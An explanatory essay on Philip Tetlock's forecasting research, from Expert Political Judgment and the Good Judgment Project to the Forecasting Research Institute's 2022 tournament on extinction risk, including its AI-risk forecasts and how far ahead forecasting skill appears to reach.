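# Philip Tetlock on long-range forecasting, from Expert Political Judgment to AI risk tournaments

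## What Tetlock's first two projects showed about distant events

Philip Tetlock is a social psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how well people predict political and economic events. He became known for two projects. In the first, he scored specialists' predictions for about twenty years and published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The second, the Good Judgment Project, entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting contest that US intelligence ran from 2011 to 2015, and won. Neither project gave much reason to think people can predict the distant future, and in 2015 Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious. In 2022 he co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament where participants estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct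 by 2100, and which has since worked mainly on AI. This seems at odds with what he wrote in 2015, though how much depends on what the first two projects measured and how far ahead their forecasts looked.

### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score most public predictions, because they are too vague. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of talks, Tetlock (2015) said that pundits claim something "could" or "might" happen, and people asked what those words mean give answers from about 10% to about 85%. Experts also misremember their own predictions. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. When he asked them to recall their answers in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, they gave numbers that were on average 31 percentage points higher than their original ones. (*Superforecasting*, Tetlock's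 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, tells this story, and Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* reprints it.) So Tetlock has forecasters write down a probability for a well-defined event with a deadline, then waits to see whether the event happens.

The Brier score is the standard way to grade the answers. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is much better than the score for a confident mistake. Squaring the difference also rewards honesty, because a person who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%. Some tournaments, including the intelligence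 contest, use an older version that adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers.

An average Brier score mixes two skills. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely do happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and no discrimination. That forecaster is only giving the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen, and an expert who can't beat the base rate isn't adding much.

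The average Brier score equals the variability of the outcomes, plus calibration error, minus discrimination. A forecaster whose calibration error exceeds their discrimination would have scored better by always predicting the base rate.

### Expert Political Judgment

Between 1984 and 2004, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three possible futures, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10 so that the ratings added up to 10. *Expert Political judgment*, on the Jason Collins blog, gives two examples: whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Each expert received questions about four countries, two in their specialism and two outside it, covering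 about seventeen variables per country.

Tetlock and Gardner reported 28,000 predictions in a 2016 article for *Wharton Magazine*, while other accounts report 82,361. The larger figure counts probability estimates, and a typical question required three, one for each possible future. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, so the two counts almost certainly describe the same data.

Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with some very simple alternatives. One was random guessing, the "dart-throwing chimp", which gets a three-way question right a third of the time. Others were mechanical rules, such as predicting no change or a continuation of the recent rate of change. The average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner stress the word "many" and complain that people retold the result as "all expert forecasts are useless",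 which they call nonsense.

The average combined two kinds of expert, which Tetlock named after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs fitted every problem to a favoured theory, whether free-market, socialist or environmentalist, and were very sure of themselves. Foxes used whatever tools seemed to suit the problem and admitted mistakes more readily. According to a passage from the 2015 book, reproduced in Goodreads' *Superforecasting Quotes*, hedgehogs failed to beat random guessing and did worse than it on longer-range questions, while foxes beat it by a modest margin. Foxes also beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, so their advantage did not come only from cautious, middling forecasts. Doctorates, access to secret information and political leanings did not explain the gap.

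Accounts differ on whether the foxes beat the mechanical rules. In the 2015 book, they barely beat rules like "no change". Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports from the main chart in the 2005 book that extrapolating each case's own trend beat every group of humans, and that formal statistical models did better still. Perhaps the foxes beat the cruder rules but lost to the better ones. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Tetlock is too hard on the experts, as *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* on the Jason Collins blog notes. Tetlock and Gardner partly concede the general point in the Wharton article, where they say that anyone can be made to look bad with intractable questions or good with easy ones.

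How far ahead were these people looking? Less far than the book's reputation suggests. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went into this in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), where "long-range" means ten years or more. Tetlock did ask for some forecasts ten and twenty-five years ahead. But by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the twenty-five-year ones. Tetlock told Muehlhauser that "short-term" in the book meant one or two years and "long-term" usually three to five, plus those few stragglers. These are the scores, with the "non-experts" being specialists who were answering outside their own field:

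| Forecasts | Calibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | .023 | .027 |
| Experts, long-term | .026 | .021 |
| Non-experts, short-term | .024 | .023 |
| Non-experts, long-term | .020 | .021 |

The 2005 book explains how to read these scores. A calibration score of .01 means that stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and .04 means a miss of about 20. A discrimination score of .01 means that the forecasts captured about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and .04 about 24%. On that scale, the experts' average miss grew from about 15 points to about 16 when they looked further ahead, and the share of variation they captured fell from about 16% to about 13%. The non-experts' calibration was slightly better on longer-range forecasts. Muehlhauser said he had expected a bigger drop,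 given how people talk about the study.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's second project dealt with much nearer events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the American intelligence agencies, wanted to know how good political forecasting could get. From September 2011 to June 2015 it ran a contest that began with five research teams. The teams had to submit probabilities every morning on the same questions, nearly five hundred in all. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited its forecasters online.

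IARPA considered its target ambitious. Tetlock told the Edge class that the goal was to beat the plain average of a crowd by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. According to *Superforecasting*, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Kokotajlo interprets these percentages as reductions in Brier score.

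A good part of the gain came from finding accurate people and putting them together. Each year the project took the top 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together for the following year. Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that the data give no sign that superforecasters are a distinct kind of person, since any group has a top 2% and Tetlock gave this one a name. Their skill does seem to be real, though. Around 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, which is hard to get from luck. A superforecaster is therefore someone a tournament has selected for top accuracy on questions that mostly resolve within a year.

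The project also ran experiments on everyone else. It gave a random subset of volunteers less than an hour of training in probability, base rates and common biases, which improved their Brier scores by 6 to 11% in every year of the contest. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd average by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. The statisticians then combined everyone's answers, giving more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result towards 0 or 100%, so that a pooled 70% might become 85%. They did this because each forecaster holds only some of the relevant information, and somebody who held all of it would be more confident. One expert told Kokotajlo that later data made the success of this final adjustment look like a fluke.

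Most of these forecasts looked one to six months ahead. They are close to useless as evidence about ten-year forecasting, and Muehlhauser treats them that way, with the exception of one chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA. The chart, which Open Philanthropy got permission to reproduce, plots accuracy against time remaining, using a measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters were roughly at chance. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

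One would not expect a flat stretch like that if accuracy fell quickly and steadily with distance. Muehlhauser suggested that the chart was at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons, but said that nobody could know. His caution seems right, because few questions in the contest stayed open for more than a year, so the far end of the chart presumably rests on a small and perhaps unusual set. At Edge, Tetlock drew a more modest conclusion from similar data, that superforecasters were about as accurate at 400 days as regular forecasters were at 80.

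### "Beyond the excruciatingly obvious"

*Superforecasting* appeared as the contest was ending. On page 243, in a passage that both Open Philanthropy and Kokotajlo quote, Tetlock sees no evidence that people who forecast politics or the economy "can predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious", such as "there will be conflicts", apart from occasional lucky hits when many people make many forecasts. He attributes this to the "butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems". The only data he offers is that expert accuracy in the research for the 2005 book "declined toward chance five years out".

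Tetlock made similar claims elsewhere. In a 2012 *Foreign Policy* article, extracted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), he and the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that most experts only marginally beat the chimp at five years, and that compared with people forecasting 15 to 20 years ahead, "Sisyphus arguably had it easier". At Edge in 2015, Tetlock said that it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the chimp five years out, and that those who managed it did no better than simple extrapolation. Another extract from the 2012 article, in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, still recommends putting numbers on long-term forecasts and scoring them, even if that takes decades.

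The published figures only partly support the claim about five years. The experts' accuracy did decline toward chance, with their discrimination score falling from .027 to .021. But a forecaster with no insight would score zero, and the lower score is still more than three quarters of the higher one.

The more striking result is how little skill the experts showed even on short-term questions. When discrimination is subtracted from calibration error, they score .004 better than someone reciting accurate base rates on the short-term questions and .005 worse on the long-term ones. Non-experts score .001 worse on the short-term questions and .001 better on the long-term ones. These are tiny differences between rounded averages. It is fair to say that experts added nothing to good base rates at three to five years, but it is nearly as fair to say so of one and two years, so distance matters less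 than page 243 implies. The averages pool three-year questions with five-year ones, so they could conceal a steeper fall at the far end, and the hedgehogs' losses to the chimp on longer questions hint at one. Even so, anyone who takes "declined toward chance" to mean a steep drop is mistaken.

The 2005 book reported almost nothing about forecasts ten years ahead, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later acknowledged in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 2015, there was still no evidence that forecasters could or could not predict events that far ahead. In 2019, Muehlhauser looked for a study that had properly scored a large and varied set of forecasts made ten or more years earlier, and found none.

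Most of the old forecasts were too vague to score, lacked probabilities, or had no baseline for comparison. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear what counts as reliable. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it had problems too. It scored a 1975 prediction about the antennas at deep-space stations in 1985 as thirteen years off, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's two projects came closest to what was needed, though neither was designed to study long horizons.

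The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that rounding 0.506127 to 0.506 in a computer simulation of the weather could produce a completely different long-term forecast, an example of what is now called the butterfly effect. Tetlock and Gardner apply this idea to politics, using the Arab Spring, which began after police in a Tunisian town humiliated a fruit seller, as they had done to others before. Observers could have said for decades that the region was prone to upheaval, but nobody could have predicted the day it would start.

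This argument is convincing for particular events but applies less to slow-moving quantities. The same chapter of *Superforecasting* gives many examples of things people predict well over long periods, such as tides, eclipses, and the death rates that a Kansas City life insurer has relied on to stay in business since 1895. Kokotajlo makes the comparison with weather and climate, where information about weather goes stale in days but information about climate lasts for decades. Chaos guarantees that some political questions are hopeless to forecast ten years ahead, but we can't tell from that alone which ones they are. The 2005 book leaned towards questions one would expect to be hopeless, such as which party would hold the legislature two elections later.

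The 2015 book's advice for people who must plan further ahead than they can forecast is to "plan for surprise". The idea comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and means planning for "adaptability and resilience", in the wording quoted on Goodreads. At Edge, Tetlock added that planners could watch for early warning signs of particular scenarios, as long as they kept revising the list from year to year. He was more guarded about very rare events, saying that calibration is very hard to measure when probabilities are one in a million or lower. But he said judgments can still be checked for coherence. For example, someone who thinks they are as likely to be paralysed in a car accident next week as in the next year has made a mistake.

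## Why Tetlock turned to distant risks, and the 25-year test

After *Superforecasting*, Tetlock still doubted that anyone could predict events far ahead, but he became interested in what forecasters with that limitation could do about distant dangers. By 2022 he was running a tournament on human extinction. In 2023 he and three co-authors published scores for a small set of 25-year forecasts he had collected decades earlier. These scores were the first test of his doubts at that range.

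### Early signs of a distant outcome

In November 2015, an audience at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, asked Tetlock about long-term forecasting. He jokingly predicted that people in 2515 would view the way we judge political debate with about as much contempt as we have for the Salem witch trials (Long Now Foundation, 2015).

Four months later, in a discussion on 8 March 2016 summarised in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock* (2016), he proposed a more practical answer, "Bayesian question clusters". Forecasters start with an outcome too distant to score, such as AI disrupting the labour market. They then list events they would expect in the next year or two if the world were heading that way, and forecast those instead. His examples were the victory of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and driverless Ubers by the end of 2017.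 For disputes such as when strong AI would arrive, he recommended an adversarial collaboration, in which each side proposes short-run questions it expects to predict better than its opponents.

By June 2019 Tetlock had numbers for the clusters. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz at an effective altruism conference, he showed a cluster for widespread robotic warfare by 2025. Subject experts had given each early sign a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the sign is if the scenario is on its way than if it isn't. They gave 2.5 to a walking robot finishing an army navigation course by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight. Someone who started out thinking the scenario had a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would multiply those odds by 2.5 if the robot succeeded, which gives a probability of about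 22%. If both signs occurred, the probability would be about 36%, assuming the signs are independent.

The arithmetic is fine, but the result depends entirely on the likelihood ratios, which nobody has a good way to check. Tetlock said the method depends on the experts being right. He also told Labenz that experts are good at generating interesting questions but that he was less sure about their answers, which would include these ratios.

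Tetlock was still sceptical of long-range forecasts. He told Labenz that forecasts to 2100 or 2300 were "way beyond anything we look at". The longest scored forecasts in his own political work ran five to ten years, and he had some 25-year forecasts that nobody had scored. He said that if people forecast poorly in the short term, one radical implication might be that long-range planning makes no sense. He allowed an exception for subjects with a very strong science base.

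Tetlock said more about this in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, first broadcast on 28 June 2019. The host, Robert Wiblin, passed on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that superforecasters do well on nearly every subject tested, from Arctic ice to Spanish bonds, so even without data on long-range forecasts, one might expect them to keep some of their edge over decades.

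Tetlock replied that it depends on how fast chance compounds in history, much as about seven shuffles destroy the order in a new pack of cards. He thought history had "substantial pockets of stability" and that superforecasters might have some advantage at five to ten years, though a shrinking one. But he didn't expect them to do a very good job a generation out, let alone a century. He didn't mind being called a pessimist. He also doubted that there are any superforecasters when history changes abruptly, which is when people most need them.

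### The case for short-sighted forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* gives the fullest case for working on these risks. Ezra Karger (an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago), Pavel Atanasov (a decision psychologist) and Tetlock wrote the technical report, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in March 2022. They consider the objection that accuracy falls to chance so fast that foresight isn't worth paying for, and argue that tournaments on existential risk are a good bet "even with moderately myopic forecasters". Even if the gains were modest and reached only one to five years ahead, they write, the expected number of lives saved would still be massive.

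Their example is a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. Preventing such a war matters more than predicting it ten years ahead, impressive as that would be. The most useful forecasters would probably notice the risk rising, change their estimates quickly and give governments time for small corrections.

This argument is persuasive for dangers that build up visibly over a few years. It is weaker for a catastrophe that comes without warning, or for one that governments could only have prevented by acting twenty years earlier. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that short-run forecasts only help if the events people are watching are precursors of the disaster. The argument also supports only asking short-run questions, and gives no reason to trust anybody's probability of extinction by 2100.

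Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving and helped pay for the report, came to a similar view. It had first assessed Tetlock's project in 2020. Its *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* explains that the charity no longer thinks the project's value necessarily depends on long-term forecasts. Superforecasters could, for instance, help a government compare policies a few months ahead during a pandemic.

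### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

To get answers to the long-run questions, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring. The organisers pick people with strong records on questions that have already resolved, and split them at random into two groups. Suppose the question is how likely an engineered pandemic is in the next 25 years. Each person in group A predicts the median answer of group B, and group B does the same for group A. Once everyone has answered, the organisers reward people for how close they came to the other group's median, so people get feedback within days instead of decades. If group B's median is 3%, someone in group A who predicted 4% earns more than someone who predicted 10%.

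This should produce honest estimates of the risk. If everyone in group B is trying to work out the truth, the best way for someone in group A to predict group B's median is to study the same evidence and try to work out the truth too. If everybody does this, nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. If everyone expects everyone else to say 50% without thinking, that answer earns the best score. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on a number beforehand. The organisers therefore need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, so that honest effort is the only equilibrium left. Karger and colleagues give a formal argument that this is possible, but accept that success also depends on practical details the mathematics doesn't cover.

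Even when the rules work, the method rewards people for predicting other people's opinions. Karger and colleagues trace the idea back to John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. A forecaster who has good private reasons to believe a probability is 10%, in a crowd that believes it is 1%, will score better by predicting close to 1%. If both groups share a mistake, the scoring rewards them for repeating it.

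Karger and colleagues acknowledge this. They call accuracy about real events the "gold standard" and reciprocal scoring a "silver standard", to be trusted only where it demonstrably cuts noise or bias or helps predict real outcomes. They propose using both by asking forecasters to give their own probability for a long-run question and to predict the other group's. They also cite a 2021 study by Karger and others in which the two measures agreed closely on short-run questions. That is encouraging, but regular feedback on short-run questions keeps good forecasters' shared opinions close to the truth, and forecasters get no such feedback about extinction.

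### Founding the institute

Funding for a tournament came before the report. *July 2021*, a list of Long-Term Future Fund awards by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes a $200,000 grant to Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, with another donor covering a further $372,000. Under the original plan, subject experts would choose ten long-run questions about existential risk and twenty short-run questions that might give early warning. Two groups of superforecasters would answer all the questions, and the long-run answers would be scored reciprocally. Experts and superforecasters would then team up to write explanations, and would earn money according to how far they moved the other team's experts towards the superforecasters' median. A sample of the public would see the forecasts with or without the explanations, to test whether good explanations made people more accurate. The organisers would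 score the short-run questions after one to three years.

Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, thought its main benefit would be estimates that outsiders found more credible than those in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. That credibility would come largely from Tetlock's reputation. But he had earned his reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year, and he expected forecasting skill to decline as questions looked further ahead.

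Open Philanthropy gave the University of Pennsylvania a further $275,000 in October 2021. *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* describes the grant as support for Tetlock's team to plan a large tournament. The aim was to learn how to get accurate forecasts about distant and sometimes hard-to-define events. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute called it "recently completed" when it announced itself that December. The core team was Tetlock as chief scientist, Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Michael Page, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs.

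The institute's stated mission was to advance "the science of forecasting for the public good". Part of its work would address gaps in the science, including how to forecast very unlikely events and outcomes too distant to observe. The rest would make forecasting more useful to decision-makers. Planned projects included more work on reciprocal scoring, a quick test for finding accurate forecasters, and a search for early signs of danger from AI. Open Philanthropy later recommended $6,305,675 over three years.

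### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Meanwhile, the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock had collected alongside the 2005 book could be checked. He had asked for them sporadically and without much design, because few researchers expected forecasters to show any skill that far ahead. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts in 2022 and 2023, and they credit Muehlhauser's prodding for the paper.

They also use the paper to correct the record on the 2005 book, which they say "presented no data bearing directly" on whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years. Tetlock had complained before about people exaggerating the book's findings. In November 2017, in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite the book as grounds for ignoring experts on Brexit. But he was partly responsible for the exaggeration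 about long horizons, because in 2015 he had used the same research to argue that prediction fails at ten years.

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. Four of the thirteen counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, as did eleven of the 34, and nine of the 34 were experts on borders. The non-experts were well-educated generalists. These are the average Brier scores over all three horizons, next to what someone would have got by reciting the overall base rate every time:

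| Topic | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | .034 | .057 | about .077 |
| Borders and secession | .097 | .092 | .128 |

The nuclear experts clearly beat the generalists, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.40, which researchers usually call small to medium. The experts' warnings were also more reliable. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the generalists. On borders, expertise made no difference, and the generalists' slightly better score could easily be luck.

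Errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, and they grew 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. Some of that growth is automatic, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and Brier scores get worse as rare events become less rare. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had come true at five years, compared with five at 25 years. A forecaster who knew only those exact base rates would have seen their Brier score rise from .023 to .105. Even on borders, the harder topic, both groups still did better than the base rate at 25 years, scoring about .15 when the base rate alone would have given .17.

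This is weak evidence. The five nuclear "events" involve only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they were on both years' lists. India had already exploded a device in 1974. The statistical test for the experts' lead greatly overstates the amount of evidence because it treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, even though a country that tests a weapon within ten years has also done so within 25.

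The answers were also crude, because forecasters had to choose from 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round very small chances down. Zero made up 65% of all answers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked slow-moving subjects to give them what they call a "sporting chance".

### How risk adds up, and the events that matter most

The same study tested whether people understand how risk accumulates. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, and each year is independent, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one war is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%. The forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but mostly by less than the formula requires, and the nuclear experts came closest to it.

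For nuclear war itself, for example, the experts on average gave a 5% chance within 10 years, 11% within 25 and 40% within 100. A constant 5% risk per decade compounds to 12% over 25 years and 40% over 100, almost exactly their answers. The generalists gave 13%, 18% and 42%, but 13% per decade compounds to about 75% over a century. Compounding group averages is only approximate, but the gap between 42% and 75% is large. This comparison tests whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, not whether they are accurate.

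No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the experts, who had thought war less likely than the generalists did, scored better over the first 25 years. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging .85 across the 10-year and 25-year questions against the generalists' .73. Tetlock and colleagues call this a "cautionary tale" because experts who dismiss a risk more readily than everyone else will look better until it happens.

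The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb has made a broader version of this objection. He argues that the severity of a war or pandemic is what matters, and that the worst few can outweigh all the others combined. A forecaster could have an excellent record on yes-or-no questions and still miss the only event that counted. In a 2022 reply, which Founders Pledge considered when it reassessed the work, Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Mellers said that the superforecasting research had never set out to measure extreme risks and that the two approaches complement each other. Tournaments are meant to identify real threats without too many false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid ruin. But anyone who prepares for some catastrophes and not others is making probability judgments, whether or not they write them down. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers conceded that it was unclear how much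 their methods improve such judgments for rare disasters.

As a partial remedy, the 2023 paper suggests replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one when the stakes are extreme. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of .980, and one who gave it 0.1% gets .998, which is hardly any worse. Under the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the stated probability, they get 4.6 and 6.9. This gives forecasters a better reason not to dismiss small risks. The rule can't show which forecaster was right unless disasters happen often enough to count, so it answers only part of Taleb's objection.

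### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between two schools. Radical Skeptics, among whom they place Taleb, hold that history is full of butterfly effects too small to measure, and that once events go off course, nobody can tell whether they will return or move further away. On this view, any apparent skill at long-range forecasting is most likely luck. Moderate Meliorists think societies are less sensitive to small accidents. They hold that stabilising forces keep some things predictable for long periods and that skilled forecasters can identify those things, though a large enough shock can defeat anyone.

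The nuclear results favour the Meliorists, who can now point to systematic evidence of skill at 25 years. Skeptics can reply that expertise didn't help on borders, and that the researchers asked easy questions in "a placid period of history". Tetlock and colleagues accept that both sides have a case, but complain that neither has said what would change its mind. A Skeptic can dismiss any success as a fluke, and a Meliorist can blame any failure on the wrong forecasters or too small a sample. Tetlock and colleagues want the two schools to design studies together and stake their reputations on the results in advance.

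The Meliorists' evidence also covers a narrow range of events, because the main comparison included only those that happened in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Nuclear war was too rare to qualify, and so is human extinction.

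## The 2022 tournament on human extinction and its first scores

In 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which was mainly about human extinction. In the call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock said the tournament would explore "how much predictive value we can extract from human judgment" on subjects that some thoughtful sceptics had dismissed as inherently indeterminate, but he didn't say how much he expected to find.

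### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reverses these numbers, but she also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80. The experts included about thirty specialists in AI, about ten in nuclear weapons, and others in biological threats or climate change. The organisers asked participants for at least three hours a week over three to four months, and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy.

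Karger described the tournament's four stages in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. First, everyone made forecasts in private. Next, superforecasters and experts joined separate teams, discussed their forecasts and revised them. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words.

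All participants gave probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Participants also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. To reward persuasion, they paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations teammates voted most useful. For the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Participants gave their own probabilities separately, without a reward, and the institute's published figures are mainly these unrewarded answers. Hadshar lists the incentives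 as an advantage over ordinary expert surveys, but for the long-run figures the advantage is indirect at best.

### The forecasts for 2100

The institute published the results in July 2023, in a report of more than 700 pages. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
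| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 30 AI specialists |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 29 AI specialists |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | Nuclear specialists |

The institute calls all of these people "domain experts", which makes it easy to confuse the 6% with the 3%.

The economist Matt Clancy relied on the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth the danger. His results changed a great deal depending on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. When the choice of group matters this much, Karger advises treating the conclusion as uncertain, and he warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups.

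The two groups agreed about some things. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. Scientists know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so forecasters had a base rate to use. Both groups also expected advanced AI within decades, the experts by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060.

They disagreed much more about what AI would do. The AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world as much. The experts still gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters 1%, so the dispute was not mainly about when powerful AI would arrive.

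According to Hadshar's summary of the debates, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend the effort needed to hunt them down. They also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Others replied that an AI could use many different weapons and might need to succeed only once, and that people would give it control of important systems for the sake of efficiency. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war, which Karger thinks may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is.

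The institute's survey of the public is another reason to be careful with all of these numbers. Several hundred people gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. After the researchers showed them the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median was one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number still on it.

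Superforecasters and experts have more practice with probabilities, or at least more settled opinions, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. But the researchers hadn't run the experiment on either group when Karger gave the interview, and he acknowledged that nobody knows how best to ask people for such small probabilities. The difference between the groups' estimates is better evidence than either estimate alone, because both groups answered the same questions in the same format.

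### Why few people changed their minds

After being paid to argue for four months, the two groups still disagreed. The largest change Karger described was in the forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The AI experts' median fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

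Karger didn't put much weight on even this change. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if each person's forecast is independent of the others, which is doubtful after months of discussion. News about AI safety during those months could also explain it.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025), Karger, Rosenberg and three colleagues, including Tetlock, offer an explanation for the deadlock. They write that the result would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". Participants had little reason to fear such feedback on their forecasts for 2100, whereas someone who makes a bad forecast about next year soon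 finds out.

Their evidence is that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run.

The first finding has another explanation. A person who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous around 2050 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line. The second finding is better evidence of bias, since believing in a danger is no reason to overestimate how many others believe in it. But superforecasters who dismiss the danger lack feedback just as much, and they barely changed their forecasts either.

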